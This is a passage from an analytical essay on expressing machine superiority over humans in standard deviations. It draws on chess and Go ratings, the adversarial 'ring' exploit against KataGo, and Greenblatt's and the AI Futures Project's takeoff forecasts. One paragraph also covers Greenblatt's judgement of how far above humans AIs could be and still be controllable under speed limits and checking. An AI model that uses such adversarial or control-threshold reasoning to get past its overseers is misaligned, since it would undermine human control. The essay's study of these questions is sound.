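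The assumption that each favourable version has a frequency of 50% matters more. If the frequency is p, two copies of each of N variants give a maximum of √(2N(1 − p)/p) SD above the mean. For 10,000 variants this is +141 SD at a frequency of 50%, +47 at 90% and +14 at 99%. We would expect high frequencies if people differ mainly because they carry rare harmful mutations, as in AI Impacts' explanation. The ideal person would then be someone with none of these mutations, and most people already have the working version of most genes.

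Hsu's argument also assumes that the effects of favourable variants keep adding up. Geneticists find that simple addition accounts for much of the inherited variation between people, but nearly everyone has close to half of the favourable variants. In the model with 10,000 coins, 99.7% of people have between 4,850 and 5,150 heads. Data from such a narrow range can't show whether the effects would still add up at 10,000 heads.

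Height shows how the extrapolation can fail. By 2022, geneticists had found about 12,000 variants that affect it. By the same formula, a person with every tall variant would be about 110 SD above average, or more than 9 metres tall. Nobody with a human body could stand at that height, because weight grows with the cube of height and the strength of bones only with the square. Giraffes, which have a different build, grow to more than half that height. Human brains may have similar constraints, such as their energy supply or the width of the birth canal, that would stop them long before +100 SD but might not apply to a machine.

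Selective breeding is the closest thing to a test, because breeders collect favourable variants over many generations. Researchers at the University of Illinois have bred maize for oil content since 1896. The original ears contained roughly 4% to 6% oil, and after a century the high-oil line contained about 20%, a shift of more than 20 of the original SDs. Among chickens raised on the same feed, a 1957 strain weighed 0.9 kg at eight weeks and a 2005 strain weighed 4.2 kg. If weights in the older strain had an SD of about 10%, that is a shift of about 36 SDs. So the best individual in a population can be far below what the population's genes would allow in other combinations. Lubkin suggested that this might be true of intelligence.

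The same experiments also show drawbacks and limits. The high-oil maize yields less grain, and fast-growing chickens are prone to lame legs and heart failure. Breeders have selected racehorses for speed for about three centuries, yet Secretariat's 1973 records in all three American Triple Crown races still stood fifty years later. Oil and meat can simply accumulate, but speed requires heart, lungs, tendons and muscles to work at their limits together. Nobody knows whether intelligence is more like oil and meat or more like speed. Even the chickens are well short of +100 SD, so breeding is better evidence for Hsu's claim that there is a lot of room above living people than for his number.

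### Where better thinking helps

More ability improves results only if the task leaves room for improvement. Nobody can predict fair coin flips better than half the time on average, so +50 SD of ability would not help. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that much of the world is like this. Small errors grow as forecasts extend further ahead, and reducing them takes exponentially more computing power, so beyond some point even a very intelligent system can't predict usefully.

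Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) examines the objection by reviewing research on human experts. Experts learn which features of a situation matter and what usually follows from them. A firefighter, for example, recognises a typical garage fire and knows at once what to do. People can learn this only where the cues are reliable and feedback is quick and clear, so weather forecasters and chess masters become real experts, while stockbrokers and parole officers often don't. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied long-range political forecasts, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, concluded that such forecasting is impossible, since the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao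 had been female, and nobody could have said how.

People may still be well below the limit on prediction. In a later forecasting tournament, Tetlock's best amateurs, the "superforecasters", predicted events 300 days away more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days away. They did so by considering many possible causes, whereas most people can simulate only about three causes and six steps in their heads. Sotala infers that a machine with a larger working memory could build much more detailed simulations, compare them with what happened and correct them.

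How much room there is to outperform the best human forecasters depends on the question. The tournament's scores run from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst, with random guessing at 0.5. In the first year, superforecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37, a gap of 0.12. By the end of the second year, superforecasters scored 0.07, so even a perfect forecaster could have beaten them by only 0.07. On questions like these, which mostly concerned the next few months, a vastly superior machine would beat the best people by less than they had already beaten the rest. Longer horizons may leave more room for improvement, up to the point where nobody can predict anything.

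That point can also move. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists worked out which measurements to take. Sotala thinks individual behaviour could become more predictable too, since simple statistical programs could already judge personality from Facebook "likes" slightly better than a person's friends could. He also thinks a machine might not foresee rare events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, but could predict their consequences better than anyone else once they had happened.

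Sotala's evidence on learning comes from a fifty-year study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. About 1% of the general population holds a patent. In the study, the figure was 3.8% for the bottom quarter of the top 1% in ability, 7.5% for the top quarter, and 19% for a group selected as the top one in 10,000, or about +3.7 SD. If extra ability stopped being useful within the human range, these figures should level off, but they keep rising. Sotala adds that human intelligence is limited partly by the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and the speed of neurons, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence stopped at the same point.

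Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction set no meaningful upper bound on AI in practice, and that an AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks. His evidence supports the first claim better than the second. It gives good reasons to expect that AI could surpass the best people wherever feedback is plentiful, but it doesn't measure by how much. On speed, he notes that an AI can learn mathematics and software security largely from existing material, whereas physics would probably need new experiments. Checking a model of how people behave also requires outside data, although he thinks recorded conversations online would supply much of it.

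## Chess and Go, where machines are already far above the best players

Machines beat the best people at chess and Go, and both games have a numerical rating scale that covers people and programs. If standard deviations can measure a machine's lead over humans in any activity, they should work for these two games.

### The Elo formula

Chess organisations rate players with a system that the physicist Arpad Elo developed in the 1950s. The difference D between two ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0:

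expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score 76%, one rated 400 points above 91%, and one rated 800 points above 99%. Each additional 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' scores by ten.

The formula also converts match results into rating differences. Lichess's *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero* describes a match between a grandmaster and an early version of a neural-network program. Tang won one game and drew six, for 4 points out of 44. The program scored 40, ten times as much, so they performed like players 400 rating points apart.

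The Elo formula is the Rasch formula with an opponent in place of a test item, and one logit is about 174 rating points. An SD figure based on Elo ratings is therefore a distance on a latent trait. As with test items, upsets are needed to estimate that distance. If Tang had lost all 44 games, his results would have shown only that the gap was large.

### Two standard deviations of about 200 points

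To compare a machine with people, we need the SD of ratings across players. This is easily confused with the SD in Elo's model, which describes how much one player's performance varies from game to game. Elo assumed that this SD was 200 points, according to a passage from his 1986 book that Lichess quotes.

Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed 201,015 players on the August 2025 list of FIDE, the international chess federation. Their ratings had a mean of 1745 and an SD of 225. The SD is close to Elo's 200 by coincidence. Grandmasters' ratings are only about half as spread out, although their form still varies from game to game.

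### Stockfish in standard deviations

Magnus Carlsen was the top-rated player in December 2026 with 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). By the 2025 mean and SD, he was 4.7 SDs above the average rated player. The strongest conventional chess program, or engine, is Stockfish. In November 2026 it was rated about 3650 on the main list of CCRL, a volunteer group that tests engines against each other. Taken at face value, that rating puts Stockfish 8.5 SDs above the average rated player and 3.8 SDs above Carlsen.

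Measuring by rarity puts the best of 201,015 players at +4.4 SD, a little below Carlsen's fixed position on the rating scale, but gives no value for Stockfish.

The answer changes a lot with the reference population. Thimons counted 1,306 grandmasters, with a median rating of 2484 and the middle half between 2409 and 2550. If their ratings are roughly normal, that implies an SD of about 105. Most people who play chess, by contrast, have no FIDE rating, and nobody has measured them all on the same scale, so the first row of this table assumes a mean of 1000 and an SD of 350.

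| Reference population | Average | SD | Carlsen | Stockfish | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All casual players (assumed) | 1000 | 350 | +5.2 | +7.6 | 2.4 SD |
| FIDE-rated players | 1745 | 225 | +4.7 | +8.5 | 3.8 SD |
| Grandmasters | 2484 | about 105 | +3.1 | +11.2 | 8.1 SD |

The gap between Carlsen and Stockfish is 846 points in every row, but it ranges from 2.4 to 8.1 SDs depending on the group used for comparison. Stockfish is also more SDs above grandmasters than above casual players, although grandmasters are much closer to it in strength. A more select group has a higher average, which reduces Stockfish's lead in points, but the SD can shrink by a larger proportion.

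FIDE's rules also affect the figure. Men once needed a rating of at least 2205 to enter the list. From 1993, FIDE lowered the threshold in steps to 1000, then raised it to 1400 in 2024 (Howard, 2026, *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development*). The mean rating of the whole list fell steeply as weaker players joined, while the mean of those above 2205 has stayed roughly constant since the early 1980s. The list's mean can therefore fall a lot without anyone playing worse. *FIDE Ratings Revisited* (vladchess, 2025) points out that many players now cluster at 1400 because of the threshold, not because they are equally good.

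Ratings don't follow a normal curve at the top either. With Thimons's mean and SD, a normal curve predicts about 35 players above 2550, whereas more than 320 people, a quarter of the grandmasters, were above that level. This doesn't affect the calculation of the distance in SDs, but the distance can't be converted into a rarity. The normal curve's figure for Stockfish, one in 10¹⁷ at +8.5 SD, is unreliable because the curve already underestimates the number of human players above 2550 by a factor of nine.

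### Why 3650 may not be on the human scale

Elo predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings. If FIDE added 500 points to every player's rating, the predictions would stay the same. The same is true of a rating list for engines, so subtracting a human rating from an engine rating makes sense only if enough games connect the two groups.

Howard describes how a prisoner named Claude Bloodgood reached second place on the United States rating list in 1997, with a rating of 2789, after organizing many events among a small, isolated group of low-rated fellow prisoners. A writer who looked at his games thought his real strength was 2300 at most.

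Top engines now play almost entirely against each other, so their ratings are tied to human ratings only indirectly. A Swedish association that also rates engines calibrated its list against human games in 2000, and every rating since then depends on a long chain of games between programs. CCRL's figures also vary between its own lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. Both lists are for variants in which the pieces start on shuffled squares, so their ratings shouldn't be expected to match the main list exactly. But the same program would be at +10.4 SD on the first and +9.3 SD on the second, and Banks strongly advises readers to consult other lists too.

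Games between engines and people could show how large the gap is, but hardly anyone now plays serious games against a top engine without a handicap. The 846-point gap implies that Carlsen would draw about three games in 200. One contributor to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), a forum discussion, was "pretty sure" that even an engine specialised for handicap games would win every normal game against any human, except perhaps for a draw in many thousands of games. One draw in 5,000 games would imply a gap of 1,600 points, or 7.1 SDs. It would take a very long match to find out which estimate is closer.

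The formula is also uncertain at this range. Elo originally used a normal curve to model how a player's performance varies from game to game, whereas the formula above uses the logistic curve. Both predict that a player with a 200-point lead will score 76%. With an 800-point gap, the weaker player scores one point in about 430 games under the normal curve and one in about 100 under the logistic. Games between people of similar strength provide little evidence about which curve is right.

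### Draws and perfect play

Draws hide differences in strength among the best engines. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports that a January 2026 version of Stockfish played 27,000 games against other engines, winning 8,937, drawing 16,705 and losing 1,358. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 points over its opponents. If we ignore the draws, it won 87% of the games, which corresponds to a lead of 327 points. Both numbers are defensible, and they differ by one human SD.

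Progress between versions looks small for the same reason. Stockfish (2026) announced that version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18, a fifth of a human SD. In the same tests, version 19 won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost.

Eventually chess ratings can't rise much further. Chess has a finite number of positions, so perfect play must exist, although nobody has worked it out as researchers did for draughts. Most experts believe a perfectly played game ends in a draw. Suppose a perfect player beat today's Stockfish in a quarter of their games and drew the rest. It would score 62.5%, a lead of only 89 rating points, or 0.4 SD. No future machine, however intelligent, could get further ahead of Stockfish in direct play than the perfect player. Such a machine could still show its superiority in positions where Stockfish starts at a disadvantage.

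### Giving people an extra piece

Handicap games, or "odds" games, avoid some of these problems because they give people a realistic chance of winning. The engine starts without one of its pieces, and we can look for the handicap at which it and a person score equally. Several people have adapted Leela Chess Zero, the neural-network engine that played Tang, for such games, independently of the regular Leela project. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these versions on his home computers.

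Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes the strictest test. Nineteen strong players competed for prize money at a chess club, where they could not get secret computer help. They had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed (a few minutes for the whole game) and played up to a dozen of them at once. In 31 games, Leela started without a rook, a handicap that people would have thought decisive until recently. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against opponents with an average rating of 2166. In every human win, the player's accuracy was at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish.

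| Engine gives up | Time | Opponents | Engine's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Club and master players, average 2166 | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average 2714 | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 1 loss in 16 games |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong | Lost 14–20 |

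The last result comes from a public challenge with a $300 prize, described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at that speed, and only Xiong, who is rated above 2700 at blitz, finished ahead. Leela often kept the position closed, which made its opponents' extra material hard to use, and people needed more than 70 moves on average to beat it.

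The size of the gap depends heavily on how much time the players have. In blitz, an extra rook is not enough for the world's top grandmasters to match Leela. In slow games, Kaufman estimates that someone rated about 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and someone rated about 2600 with an extra knight. If he is right, Carlsen should comfortably win a slow match with an extra knight. The evidence for the knight estimate is thin, though. In January 2025, the American grandmaster Joel Benjamin led Leela 4–3 with one game left in a slow match at knight odds (Blass, 2025, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*).

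These results allow a rough estimate in SDs. Kaufman values a missing knight at about 3 and a missing rook at about 4, where the pawn in front of the king's bishop is worth 1. The break-even rating is 2600 with a knight missing and 2400 with a rook missing, so one unit lowers the engine's rating by 200 points. If every unit had the same effect, an engine with no handicap would be at 3200, or +6.5 SD. There is no good reason to expect the relationship to be linear, but the estimate at least starts from games against people. CCRL's figure gives +8.5 SD, and the forum contributor's guess about draws gives +11.8 SD.

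Odds games also test a special skill. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that creating tension matters much more in them than playing the best moves, and that the engine often has to make its position even worse to get chances. A person with an extra rook wants to simplify. Leela's odds versions are good at preventing this, but ordinary Stockfish isn't designed to. One amateur, rated around 2100 on Lichess at fast games, reported beating Stockfish 16 at rook odds on the first attempt. So an engine near the top of the rating lists can be much worse than a specialised one at beating people from a bad position.

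### AlphaGo Zero and the scale in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones. DeepMind published Elo ratings for its Go programs in 2017. The version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739, the version called Master 4,858, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself, 5,185. The best professionals were then rated a little over 3,600, so AlphaGo Zero was more than 1,500 points above them. Forecasters have also used the rise in AlphaGo Zero's rating during training to estimate how many SDs of ability a tenfold increase in computation adds.

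The ratings predicted results between these programs well. The formula predicts that AlphaGo Zero should score 87% against Master, and it actually scored 89%. The link to human players was much weaker, because it depended on a handful of games against people, none of them played by AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind added these games, which earlier AlphaGo versions had played against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings from self-play alone came out unrealistically high.

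Handicap games confirm that the gap was large. In January 2018, the top-ranked Go player Ke Jie lost to Tencent's program Fine Art despite starting with a two-stone advantage.

### The exploit against KataGo

In 2022, researchers led by Tony Wang and Adam Gleave trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. It trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, rather than against improving copies of itself as in self-play, and could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. Its first successful method made KataGo end the game too early under a particular set of scoring rules. Many Go players dismissed these wins as a technicality.

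The next method, which was harder to dismiss, won the attacker more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be far stronger than any professional. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. A human player of moderate strength would see that the ring is in danger. KataGo plays as if it were safe until it is too late, and loses a huge number of stones at once.

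People could learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, newspapers reported in February 2023. He had no computer help while playing.

Elo ratings can't describe these results, because they give each player a single number and the results form a circle: the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats humans, and humans beat the attacker. A 97% score puts the attacker about 600 points above KataGo, and therefore far above the best professionals, but it plays ordinary Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily.

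KataGo's developers responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. This helped against the known attack, but in 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including several members of the original team, trained a new attacker that beat the improved version in 91% of games. They also tried two defences of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, but a new attacker still won 81% of games against the final version. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and an attacker won 78% of games. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

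The ring exposes a single blind spot, and people have blind spots too. KataGo's lead over professionals in ordinary games is as large as it was before. Nobody could search for a person's weaknesses in the same way, since no one will play millions of games without getting tired or learning from them. But the ability to learn is part of the difference between a person and KataGo. A professional who lost to the ring once would look out for it in the next game, whereas KataGo, whose network doesn't change between games, lost to Pelrine fourteen times.

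The rating is an average over the opponents a program usually meets, and before 2022 none of them was looking for this weakness. That average is the right number for predicting the result of KataGo's next game against a professional who plays normally. It is a poor guide to how KataGo would do against someone who has studied it in order to beat it, and nobody learned from the rating that a strong amateur could win 14 games out of 15.

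## Forecasts that state the distance in standard deviations

Chess and Go programs have played against people, so we know at least roughly how far ahead the programs are. Forecasters of AI takeoff want a similar figure for a machine that does research better than anyone alive, but they have no such machine to test. Instead, they estimate how much ability each increase in computing adds and extend the trend past the level of the best people.

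In June 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, estimated that AI would be about six standard deviations (SDs) above the best human researchers a year after it took over AI research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, uses SDs to define superintelligence.

### Six standard deviations in a year

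Greenblatt's estimate, in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, starts at the point where AI has fully automated research at an AI company. By this he means that progress would slow by less than 5% if the company took all but five or ten people off the work. He measures progress after that point in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new algorithm achieves what would otherwise have taken ten times as much computation, effective compute has risen by one order of magnitude (OOM). The calculation has four steps:

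1. When research becomes fully automated, the AI is slightly worse than the best people. It is 0.5 SD below them in AI research and 1 SD below them in other research.
2. Over the next year, effective compute rises by 6 OOMs. This is Greenblatt's median guess, and it equals about five years of progress at the pace of 2025.
3. Each OOM adds about 1.2 SD of ability.
4. Six OOMs therefore add 7.2 SD, which puts the AI 6.7 SD above the best people in AI research and 6.2 SD above them in other research. Greenblatt rounds this to about 6.

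The SD here measures the spread among people in one profession. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 SD above the median, so the AI would be at about +11 SD, further ahead of the best person than the best person is ahead of an ordinary member. Greenblatt thinks the limit of human ability is probably 7 to 9 SD above the median, which would put +11 SD out of reach for any human. He still suspects that on most tasks the AI would not be hugely different in kind from the best possible human.

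The 6 SDs describe a single copy of the AI and don't reflect how many copies there are or how fast they work. Twenty million copies of an average researcher would still be at 0 SD. Greenblatt assumes that each OOM also triples the number of copies and makes each one 1.25 times as fast. The company starts the year with 20,000 copies working at 50 times human speed and ends it with about 20 million working at 200 times human speed.

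He uses the figure to judge whether people could control such systems. He thinks AIs 4 SD above the human range might just barely be controllable with strict limits on their speed and numbers and a great deal of human checking, but the AIs he expects after a year probably would not be. An error of 2 SD in the estimate could therefore change the conclusion.

### The evidence for 1.2 SD per order of magnitude

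Greenblatt describes the 1.2 as his sense that the true value is a bit above 1, with huge error bars. He draws on four kinds of evidence, which give very different results:

| Evidence | SDs per OOM | AI's lead over the best human after 6 OOMs, starting 1 SD below |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 0.7 to 1 | 3 to 5 SD |
| OpenAI's reasoning models | about 1 | 5 SD |
| AlphaGo Zero's training | 2 to 4 | 11 to 23 SD |
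| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 | 11 to 35 SD |
| Greenblatt's overall guess | 1.2 | 6 SD |

**Exams.** When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported how the model and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, ranked among human test-takers. On the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 40th percentile and GPT-4, without image input, at about the 83rd. On the normal curve, these are −0.25 SD and +0.95 SD, a gain of 1.2 SD. Greenblatt made the same conversion for other exams. The gain was 0.5 SD on the SAT, a test for American college applicants; 1.0 SD on the mathematical part and 1.4 SD on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants; and 1.9 SD on an advanced high-school calculus exam. He took 1 SD as the typical gain. GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, or 1 to 1.5 OOMs more, so each OOM added between 0.7 and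 1 SD.

The individual gains are less precise than they look. GPT-3.5 got the lowest possible grade in calculus, which OpenAI reported as the 0th to 7th percentile, while GPT-4's grade covered the 43rd to 59th. The gain was at least 1.3 SD, but the percentiles set no upper limit on it. Greenblatt warns that at the other end of the scale, a shortage of hard questions can make a gain look too small.

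A percentile also depends on who else took the exam. OpenAI's best-known claim was that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. Eric Martínez, a researcher at MIT, re-examined this claim in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024). He found that a figure near the 90th percentile matched results from a February sitting in Illinois. Many people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than other candidates. Martínez compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups, and the normal curve turns his percentiles into SDs:

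| Comparison group | Whole exam | In SDs | Essays only | In SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th percentile | +1.28 | | |
| July candidates | about 68th | +0.47 | about 48th | −0.05 |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | +0.31 | about 42nd | −0.20 |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | −0.05 | about 15th | −1.04 |

GPT-4's score was 298 out of 400 in every row. Comparing GPT-4 with people who passed instead of the February candidates lowers its position by 1.3 SD, which is more than Greenblatt expects AI to gain from a tenfold increase in effective compute. On the essays, the part of the exam closest to a lawyer's work, GPT-4 was one SD below people who passed.

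Greenblatt did not use the bar exam, and his method is less vulnerable to this problem than OpenAI's claim because he subtracts one model's position from another's, and a stronger comparison group lowers both. But the group's spread still matters. If AI researchers varied half as much as SAT candidates, a gain of 1 SD among SAT candidates would be a gain of 2 SD among researchers. Greenblatt acknowledges that he estimates SDs within a profession partly from tests taken by a much broader population. He doubts that this matters much compared with other sources of error, but in chess, the choice of casual players or grandmasters as the comparison group changed the gap in SDs between Carlsen and Stockfish by more than a factor of three.

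**Reasoning models.** In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI released o1-preview, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Greenblatt found that each model was about 1 SD better than the one before on Codeforces, a programming contest website, and the AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks the increase from o1-preview to o1 was probably similar. That again gives about 1 SD per tenfold increase in compute.

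The tenfold figures refer to reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts problems and learns from whether its answers were right. Contest problems suit this kind of training because a computer can check the answers, so progress on them may be faster than progress in research. On the other hand, OpenAI scaled up only one stage of training, and Greenblatt thinks the gain might have been larger if it had scaled up all the stages in the best proportion.

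On average, people whose brains are one SD larger (about 12% more volume) have IQs about 0.3 SD higher. Since 1.12²⁰ is about 10, a tenfold larger brain would be 20 SD above average in size and, if the trend continued, 6 SD above average in IQ. Greenblatt then considers two reasons to lower this figure. AI developers usually increase training data along with model size, so a model ten times as large takes about a hundred times as much computation, and the gain per tenfold increase in computation is only 3 SD. Larger brains may also have more connections per unit of volume. If connections grew with the square of volume, the result would again be about 3 SD.

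This extrapolation goes far beyond the data. Someone 3 SD above average in brain size has only about twice the brain volume of someone 3 SD below, but the calculation extends the relationship to a tenfold difference. The correlation may also have other causes, since ageing shrinks the brain and lowers test scores, and harmful mutations might do both. An elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours, so the same rule would put elephants at about +3 SD. This isn't a decisive objection, because elephant brains are organised differently, but it shows that the rule holds at best for brains of one design. Greenblatt gives this evidence little weight, though it raises his overall guess.

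DeepMind published a graph of AlphaGo Zero's rating during training. Greenblatt reads it as showing that one version reached 2400 after 15 hours, roughly the level of the 1,000th best human, and 4000 after 40 hours, somewhat above the best human. If 100,000 people play Go seriously, the 1,000th best is at +2.3 SD and the best is at +4.3 SD. So the program gained about 1.9 SD while its total computation rose by a factor of 2.7, or 0.43 orders of magnitude. That is a little over 4 SD per order of magnitude.

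Greenblatt considers this figure too high. Comparing two moments in one training run can make progress look faster than it would be between two separately trained programs, each of the best size for its budget. DeepMind's final version was larger and seems to have needed more computation to reach the same two ratings. The programs also search through possible moves while they play, and he thinks the gain might be closer to 1 SD per OOM without this search. The method also leaves out AlphaGo Zero's gains beyond a rating of 4000, because they have no human percentile.

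All the direct evidence from language models therefore points to about 1 SD per OOM or slightly less. Greenblatt chose a higher figure because of the brain and Go figures, and because he expects effective compute to bring larger returns once AI is good enough to automate research. That expectation is reasonable, but nobody can check it until such an AI exists. He has also said that a company might get 1.3 or 1.4 SD per OOM if it put all its effort into ability rather than more copies or higher speed.

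### Ranks instead of standard deviations

Greenblatt also describes a rank-based model, which gives a much smaller lead. In this model, each order of magnitude improves the AI's rank in a profession by a factor of 20, for example from 2,000th best to 100th best. Once the AI is the best on our Earth, a further tenfold gain in rank makes it as good as the best person on ten Earths.

Six OOMs improve the rank by a factor of 20⁶, or 64 million, which Greenblatt rounds to 100 million. For an AI that starts as the 100th best in its field, the first factor of 100 makes it the best, and the remaining factor of a million makes it as good as the best person across a million Earths. If each Earth has 2 million people in the profession, that is one person in 2 trillion, or +7.1 SD on the normal curve. This is 2.2 SD above the best person on our Earth, whereas the SD model put the same AI about 6 SD above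 that person.

The AI in the table starts about 1 SD below the best of 2 million people, which is nearly the same as ranking 100th among them.

| OOMs gained | SD model (1.2 SD per OOM) | Rarity | Rank model (20-fold per OOM) | Rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +4.0 SD | 1 in 32,000 | +3.9 SD | 1 in 20,000 |
| 2 | +6.4 SD | 1 in 13 billion | +5.2 SD | 1 in 8 million |
| 4 | +8.8 SD | 1 in 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | +6.2 SD | 1 in 3.2 billion |
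| 6 | +11.2 SD | 1 in 5 × 10²⁸ | +7.1 SD | 1 in 1.3 trillion |

The two models diverge because each additional SD on the normal curve is a larger jump in rarity than the last. Moving from the top 1 in 20 to the top 1 in 400 makes someone 20 times as rare and adds about 1.2 SD, so in that range an OOM has the same effect in both models. But a person at +5 SD would need to become about a thousand times as rare to gain another 1.2 SD, and a machine at +9.8 SD about 300,000 times as rare. An OOM that always multiplies rarity by 20 therefore adds fewer and fewer SDs, while one that always adds the same number of SDs multiplies rarity by more each time.

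Greenblatt prefers the SD model overall. He says it fits the gaps between o1-preview, o1 and o3 better than the rank model does. The exam results don't help much in choosing between the two models, because the rank model applies only to the top quarter of people and GPT-3.5 mostly scored below that.

Greenblatt's main argument comes from Go. He supposes that someone built the best possible Go program with 10²⁵ calculations, which is 3 to 8 OOMs more effective compute than programs needed to first beat the best human. He is confident that this program would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. Under the rank model, a program 3 OOMs past the human level would only match the best player from 8,000 Earths, which seems far too weak, but one 8 OOMs past it would match the best from 26 billion. The example therefore counts against the rank model only if the program is less than about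 7 OOMs past the human level. His belief about the billion Earths is an intuition, since nobody has seen those players, but it is plausible because Ke Jie lost to a program even with a two-stone handicap in his favor.

He thinks the rank model is more accurate near the top of the human range, because machines have historically taken longer to get from good to best than the SD model predicts. A mixture of the two models would put the AI between +7 and +11 SD. The lower end is well within the limit he sets for systems that people might just control, which is 4 SD above the best human, and the upper end is beyond it.

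Both models extrapolate from human ranks. The rank model measures ability by rarity throughout, in a hypothetical population that gets larger and larger. The SD model uses rarity only to set the size of the unit, then treats each SD as a fixed amount of some underlying ability that continues beyond the range of human variation. The SD model therefore doesn't require that a human at +11 SD be possible, but it does require equal steps in ability, which ranks can't establish.

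Greenblatt also sketches a method that doesn't use effective compute. Suppose AI took two years to improve from the level of a median employee at an AI company to the level of its best researchers. If the year after full automation brings five years' worth of progress at the same pace, AI will cover that gap another 2.5 times. He puts the median employee at about +1.5 SD in the wider field and the best researchers at about +4.5 SD, so the gap is 3 SD and AI would gain 7.5 SD in that year.

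This is close to the 7.2 SD of the main estimate, but the two years were only an example. If AI crosses the gap in one year while automation is already making progress three times as fast, the gap equals three years of ordinary progress. Five years of ordinary progress would then cover the gap 1.7 times, for a gain of 5 SD. This method has an advantage because someone could measure how long AI takes to cross this range, while no one can measure the returns to effective compute above it in advance.

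### Superintelligence as twice the gap from median to best

The AI Futures Project doesn't estimate how far above people AI will be after a given time. It fixes a distance and asks when AI will reach it. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines two milestones in this way:

- A **superintelligent AI researcher** (SIAR) exceeds the best human researcher at an AI company by twice as much as that person exceeds the company's median researcher. The comparison is in research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results.
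- An **artificial superintelligence** (ASI) exceeds the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

"Twice as much" needs a scale, and the project supplies one in a footnote. Imagine drawing an unlimited number of researchers from the process that produced the company's actual staff, for instance by sampling from parallel Earths. Let p be the share of them that the AI outperforms. The AI's position is then s = Φ⁻¹(p), the formula that test publishers use for IQ without the rescaling to a mean of 100. An AI counts as a SIAR when

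s(SIAR) − s(best) = 2 × (s(best) − s(median))

The median researcher is at 0 by definition. The project's model places the best at the 99.9th percentile, or +3.1 SD, which is about right for a company with 1,000 researchers. A SIAR must be 6.2 SD above the best researcher, at +9.3 SD. On a normal curve, one researcher in 1.4 × 10²⁰ would reach that level, equivalent to the best researcher from about 140 quadrillion such companies.

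The threshold depends heavily on the size of the staff. With 100 researchers, the best would be at +2.3 SD and a SIAR at +7.0 SD, or one in 700 billion. With 10,000 researchers, the best would be at +3.7 SD and a SIAR at +11.2 SD, or one in 3 × 10²⁸. Hiring more people of the same quality would therefore raise the threshold for superintelligence by several SDs, even though the company's best researcher would be only a little better. The threshold also depends on the choice to require twice the gap between the median and best researchers. An AI that exceeded the best researcher by that gap only once would be at +6.2 SD, or about one in 3.5 billion.

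Taken literally, the definition also fails if biology limits human ability. An AI only slightly better than the best possible human would outperform everyone in the unlimited sample, so s would be infinite and the AI would count as a SIAR.

The project's model avoids the problem in practice because it never samples these people. It assumes that AI research taste rises by a constant number of human SDs for each tenfold increase in effective compute, then converts the SDs into a value for research, with a ceiling. Greenblatt's SD model also assumes a constant rise in SDs. This is the most important assumption in both forecasts, so they can't count as independent support for it.

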